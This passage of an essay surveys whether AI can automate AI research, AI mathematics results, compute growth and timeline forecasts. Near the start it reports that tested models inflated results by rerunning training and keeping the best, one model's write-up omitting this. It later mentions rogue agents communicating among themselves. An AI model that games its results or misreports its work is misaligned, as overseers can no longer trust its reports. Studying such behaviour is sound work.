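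*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on SDPO, a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen SDPO. Epoch AI gave each model a strong baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access, and asked it to invent something better than the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and for the same running time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

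Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance typically moves a score by a point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

Newer models probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and making one work.

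In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and GPUs for experiments. One or two of each paper's original researchers graded the agent's work on a six-point conference scale. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

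The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the network, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agents' automatic reviewer pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

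Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget would hardly have helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that computing power isn't the bottleneck for current research agents.

Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. The results may also soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

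### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have already supplied some of the missing ideas. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, though a few years ago people mocked such models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In the last few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

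The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is especially relevant. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and rules that each link two of them, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can try each value for one variable and follow the rules to the rest. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

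Many results depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. One concerns the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A large model can therefore find an idea that specialists had missed for 24 years.

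### Why mathematics may be easier

In mathematics, a program can often check an answer that nobody knew before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this reason. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is extremely hard, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments.

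This means a model can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. In the summer, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took $2,000 as the limit for each problem, and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other attempts had failed. Failed attempts add to the cost but don't make the successful proofs less certain.

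Ideas in machine learning have no such checker. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the reviewer accepts nine good ones and about 50 bad ones, and only experiments can separate them. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their automatic reviewer was even that accurate, because it had reviewed only bad papers. The experiments can also take a lot of computing time. Khatri's team used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales, more than 130 times what Epoch AI gave each model.

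A famous conjecture also comes with the question already stated. Sutskever says that models generalise badly, but somebody still has to work out what to try and what would count as a fix. This kind of work limits the benefit of AI even in mathematics. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of only about 50%, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems worth proving and make the results clear, and AI is still bad at some of this work.

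The ideas that Hinton's critics consider missing differ in how easily a machine could test them. Learning more from little text should be among the easiest to test. A network with 100 million parameters can read 100 million words once in about three minutes on a single fast chip, and the loss measures how well it has learned. An automated search could try thousands of changes in a week, then test the best ones on larger networks. LeCun's world models eventually have to work on real robots, which can't run faster than real time. Sutton's continual learning may be the hardest to test, because finding out whether a system keeps improving over a year in a job takes a year, unless someone can simulate the job.

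### The paper Hinton signed

In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published a paper on what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. The others included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they all wrote in a personal capacity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. It focuses on a version that needs better software but no new chips, and it counts data, algorithms and entirely new approaches to AI as software.

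Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. At Anthropic, the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI systems reached expert level, a single developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But they also say that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, and that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

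Much of their argument depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. After full automation, more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips, but each further doubling of total effort also requires twice as much work as the last. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate. If r is below 1, each doubling of effort takes longer than the one before. At 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the one before, and at 1.9 it takes 46% less.

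Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They call the evidence on computing "mixed", for the reason Whitfill and Wu found. If experiments must grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. A large training run can also take three months or more, regardless of the number of researchers.

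In 2024 Hinton ranked data and computation above new ideas. He has now signed a paper arguing that ideas alone might speed up progress on existing chips, once large models can produce those ideas. The two views are compatible, because scaling would produce the models that come up with the ideas. His signature doesn't show that he accepts every estimate in the paper, and the evidence for automation mostly concerns more routine work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, but the ideas Hinton's critics want would themselves be paradigm shifts. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

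### Hinton's experiment with GPT

Hinton's recent experience fits that description. In his 6 October account, the old idea he discussed with GPT concerned the wake-sleep algorithm, which he and colleagues published in 1995. The algorithm trains two networks together: one infers hidden causes from data, such as the pen strokes behind a handwritten digit, and the other generates data from those causes. In the wake phase, the first network infers the causes of real examples, and the second learns to reproduce the examples from them. In the sleep phase, the second generates examples, and the first learns to recover the causes that produced them.

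Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026) reports that GPT found a problem in Hinton's new idea and suggested an experiment. GPT tried the idea on a small dataset, judged the result promising, and said it needed a larger one, so Hinton told it to go ahead. He compared working with GPT to having a very clever graduate student.

GPT criticised the idea, proposed the test and wrote the code, but Hinton supplied the idea. An experiment that finishes in minutes also can't show whether a method will work in a large network. Hinton's capsules also beat larger convolutional networks on small images.

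## What each position implies for forecasts

If Hinton is right that AI's progress has come mostly from scale, a forecaster can project its capability from quantities people count and plan years ahead, such as spending, chips and power stations. If an idea is missing, as his critics say, progress depends on a discovery, and nobody knows when it will come. A forecaster who isn't sure which of them is right has to combine the projection with an estimate of how long the discovery will take.

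### A projection and a waiting time

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that scale is enough and that some milestone needs between 300 and 3,000 times as much training compute as today's largest model. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time it takes to grow by a factor M is

years = log(M) / log(5)

This gives 3.5 years for a factor of 300 and 5.0 years for 3,000. If growth instead falls to 1.5-fold a year after three years, when compute has reached 125 times today's level, the remaining factor of 2.4 to 24 takes another 2.2 to 7.8 years. The milestone then arrives after 5.2 to 10.8 years. The estimate of the compute needed is the same in both cases, but the range of possible dates grows from less than a year and a half to more than five and a half years.

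Suppose instead that the milestone needs one discovery, that the chance of making it is 10% each year, and that existing computers are good enough to use it. The chance that it comes within n years is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If the chance of success is 10% each year, the chance of succeeding is 41% within five years, 65% within ten and 88% within 20. The average wait is ten years. After a decade without success, the average remaining wait is still ten years, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. In practice, a decade of failure would suggest that 10% was too optimistic.

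The last column of the table is for someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right. In the compute column, all values between 5.2 and 10.8 years are equally likely.

| Milestone reached within | If compute is enough | If a discovery is missing | Half weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 41% | 20% |
| 8 years | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| 10 years | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| 15 years | 100% | 79% | 90% |
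| 20 years | 100% | 88% | 94% |

On the compute view, the middle 80% of the probability lies between 5.7 and 10.3 years. The mixture widens that range to between 2.1 and 15.3 years but barely changes the median, which falls from 8.0 to 7.7 years. Doubts about scale can therefore make very early and very late dates much more likely while leaving a forecaster's best guess almost unchanged.

A discovery may be useful only with more compute, in which case the milestone requires both. AI systems might also raise the yearly chance of a discovery. If that chance were 30% instead of 10%, the chance of a discovery within ten years would be 97%.

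### How fast computing power can grow

The compute projection depends heavily on when growth slows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest training runs would double every year, reaching 32 times today's share after five years. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but not indefinitely. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years.

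Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

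Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI data centres worldwide will have more than 100 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. More than 50 gigawatts would be in the United States, equal to almost 5% of the country's generating capacity. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses then being discussed for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, or 500 to 15,000 times what GPT-4 probably used.

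Epoch AI's publications differ on when growth will slow. The November page projects that current trends will continue through 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that, if those trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025 and require hundreds of billions of dollars.

However, Epoch AI expected a slowdown soon, based on an analysis of lead times. A company can rent chips almost at once, but building a data centre takes one to two years and building a chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, so investors who want to see results before paying for the next step have to wait longer each time. By this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035, whereas simple extrapolation gives 2030.

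The leading developers can also take only so much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world total. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't think progress would then stop, because companies can keep adding chips on a flat budget, and the chips will keep improving.

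The cloud companies that pay for most of this are running short of cash. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing about 23%. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

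Analysts expect spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly flat until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. With flat spending, the computing power that companies buy each year would grow only as fast as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that chips' computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, almost exactly the slow rate in the example above. But analysts have greatly underestimated this spending before. The Next Web reports that their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

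Developers can also borrow. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for it. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt for chips, which Broadcom, a supplier, had partly guaranteed, but wanted 8.5% on a riskier part without the guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute, though this arrangement works only while suppliers are willing to share the risk.

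Local opposition could lengthen the lead times. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. A developer that loses such a vote may have to find another site with enough power.

### Task length and a slowdown in computing

To turn compute into a forecast of capability, researchers often use METR's time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. A simple version is

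chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If s is 1, a model with a time horizon of 40 hours will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person ten hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

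*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, gives GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 4 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about nine doublings.

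Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if computing grew more slowly. In their model, a system's horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, which need computing too. If growth in computing halves, both factors eventually grow half as fast, and so does the horizon:

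future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate doubles the time between one doubling of the horizon and the next.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. Horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests. The line flattened somewhat at the top, which may be because Meta trained the Llama models on the same text whatever their size, so the balance between size and data changed between models. Correcting for this with DeepMind's loss formula raised the share explained to 95%.

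Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

So far these dates look much too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, or two doublings from a working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI will reach that length around the middle of 2027, about two years before the study's date for no slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months, as they had from 2019 to 2025.

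The speed-up also fits poorly with their central equation. Horizons began to grow nearly twice as fast, but Epoch AI's figures show no similar change in the growth of training compute. The most likely cause is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It uses a lot of compute, but nobody could have predicted it by extending a curve of pretraining compute. The faster rate may not last, because developers can shift compute into reinforcement learning only until it takes up most of the budget. The model also doesn't account for AI researchers possibly making up for a shortage of compute, which would shorten the delays.

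The time horizon covers only part of what people do at work. For its November update, METR added tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

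*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from comparing tidy test problems with everyday work, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But anyone who uses the trend to predict when AI will do a researcher's job should expect a later date than the chart suggests.

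### Forecasts and their assumptions

The forecasters below mean different things by success, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | digital networks learn and share knowledge better than brains |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI outperforms the best programmers in 2027 | AI speeds up its own development |
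| Sutskever | November 2025 | a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | someone finds a way to make models generalise better |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability in 5 to 10 years | one or two more breakthroughs |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI does all software developers' work within one year and science at Nobel level within two | current methods keep improving with scale |
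| LeCun | January 2026 | no date; never from language models alone | AI needs a world model learned from more than text |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI may do AI research projects that take months by mid-2028 | recent trends continue |

Hinton and Sutskever both gave a range of 5 to 20 years, although Sutskever thinks an essential idea is missing and Hinton was mostly impressed by what scale had already achieved. The range is wide enough to fit either view. Hinton said at the time that he had little confidence in his estimate, which had previously been 30 to 50 years or more.

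Hassabis's forecast already combines the two kinds of progress. Kahn reports from Davos that Hassabis said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and get better at long-term memory, reasoning and planning. His standard is also higher than most, since he wants AI to match the greatest scientists and artists, and he thinks making an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. He put the chance of such a system within the decade at 50%. The AI proofs of 2026 are progress toward his standard but don't meet it.

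Amodei's first deadline is almost here. According to Stan, AI was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic approved by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. But a developer's work also includes deciding what to build and judging whether it is any good.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems that write software take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a year. In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario with one that put fully automated coding several years later. Faster growth in METR's time horizons has since weakened the case for the later date, while Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google support it.

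Hinton's forecasts have moved earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. He was 78, and an average man of that age can expect to live about ten more years. In October he said, in the interview that 虎嗅网 summarised, that there may be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety tests if models keep improving quickly and AI begins to help build its successors. He didn't say that AI would surpass people by then.

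### How earlier predictions turned out

Both sides have made predictions that can now be checked. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it from text. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly. He was wrong about what a network can learn from text, but his doubts about domestic robots have held up.

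Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" two months later. GPT-4 followed in 2023 and reasoning models in 2024. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* found no sign of a wall in 2026, when the longest time horizon was 12 hours, and the record has more than tripled since. Marcus was partly right about pretraining, since GPT-4.5 was a disappointment and developers had to add reinforcement learning, but he was wrong if he meant that deep learning as a whole would stall. Anyone who predicts a wall has to say which resource or method will stop working, because developers can switch to another.

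Believers in scale have made a different kind of mistake. In 2023 TIME suggested that models might have 100 trillion connections, as many as the human brain, by 2028, but the largest known models have barely grown since GPT-4. TIME extrapolated the trend in size just as developers were finding better uses for their computing power. Training a network that large on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, four times the upper end of Epoch AI's 2024 range for a single campus in 2030, although a mixture of experts could have that many parameters with far less compute.

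Forecasters can predict the supply of AI chips fairly well a year ahead, but they are much worse at predicting what the chips will make possible. In 2025 AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have AI chips equal to 18 million H100s by the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The same scenario did badly on AI's abilities, at least by Naam's comparison. The tasks it projected AI could complete with 80% success were more than 110 times as long as those reported inside OpenAI and Google.

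Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Even at Anthropic, his own company, the share was only a little over 80% after 14 months. He was right that the share would rise, but his timing was somewhat too early for Anthropic and further off for software in general, partly because other firms adopted the tools more slowly.

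Hinton made his best-known mistaken forecast in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But in 2025 the writer Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, and that radiologists' pay had risen sharply.

In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton gave several reasons why his prediction failed, including that he had misjudged demand. When AI helps radiologists read scans faster, each scan costs less, so doctors order more of them. If a radiologist reads twice as many scans an hour and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

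He had also misjudged the job. He based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans, but most radiologists also discuss treatment with patients and other doctors. Besides these errors about employment, he was wrong about how soon the technology would be ready, and he admits he was "way early". In 2021 AI could match specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality, but it couldn't read the full range of scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all of them eventually.

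Hinton was too optimistic about how soon AI would take over one profession and, by his own later account, decades too pessimistic about AI in general. Knowing that a larger network may soon be able to do a task doesn't help much in predicting when hospitals will buy the network, regulators will approve it or patients will accept it.

### Huang's attack and Hinton's answer

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used this record to dismiss Hinton. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said on Ezra Klein's podcast (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang's main example was radiology. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he argued that reading images is one of a radiologist's tasks, but the job's purpose is to diagnose and care for patients, so faster reading lets a hospital treat more people and hire more doctors. Hinton had given much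 the same explanation in June.

When Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI leads to disaster, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton had already conceded most of this in August, when he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess". The figures attributed to him are inconsistent, which supports that description. In September he called 10% a reasonable estimate but said nobody knew how to make a good one, and in October he reportedly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 1% (Alpañés 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*). News reports also differ on whether the higher figures refer to human extinction or the collapse of society.

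Huang's own figure is no better supported. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang had said there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Ruling something out completely takes stronger evidence than calling it possible, and Huang sells the chips that developers use to train larger models.

"All" is also an exaggeration. In 2020 Hinton said that deep learning would be able to do everything, given more breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. Events since then have mostly supported his prediction.

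Hinton answered in an interview with the Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He gave the example of AI agents that go rogue and communicate among themselves, which people used to consider far-fetched and which, he said, has now happened. His argument for caution doesn't depend on whether the chance is 10% or 1%, since few people would board the bus at 1% either, but it does assume that AI will become more capable than people. His mistaken forecast about radiologists is poor evidence against that assumption, because much of the error is explained by demand for scans and by the work radiologists do besides reading them.
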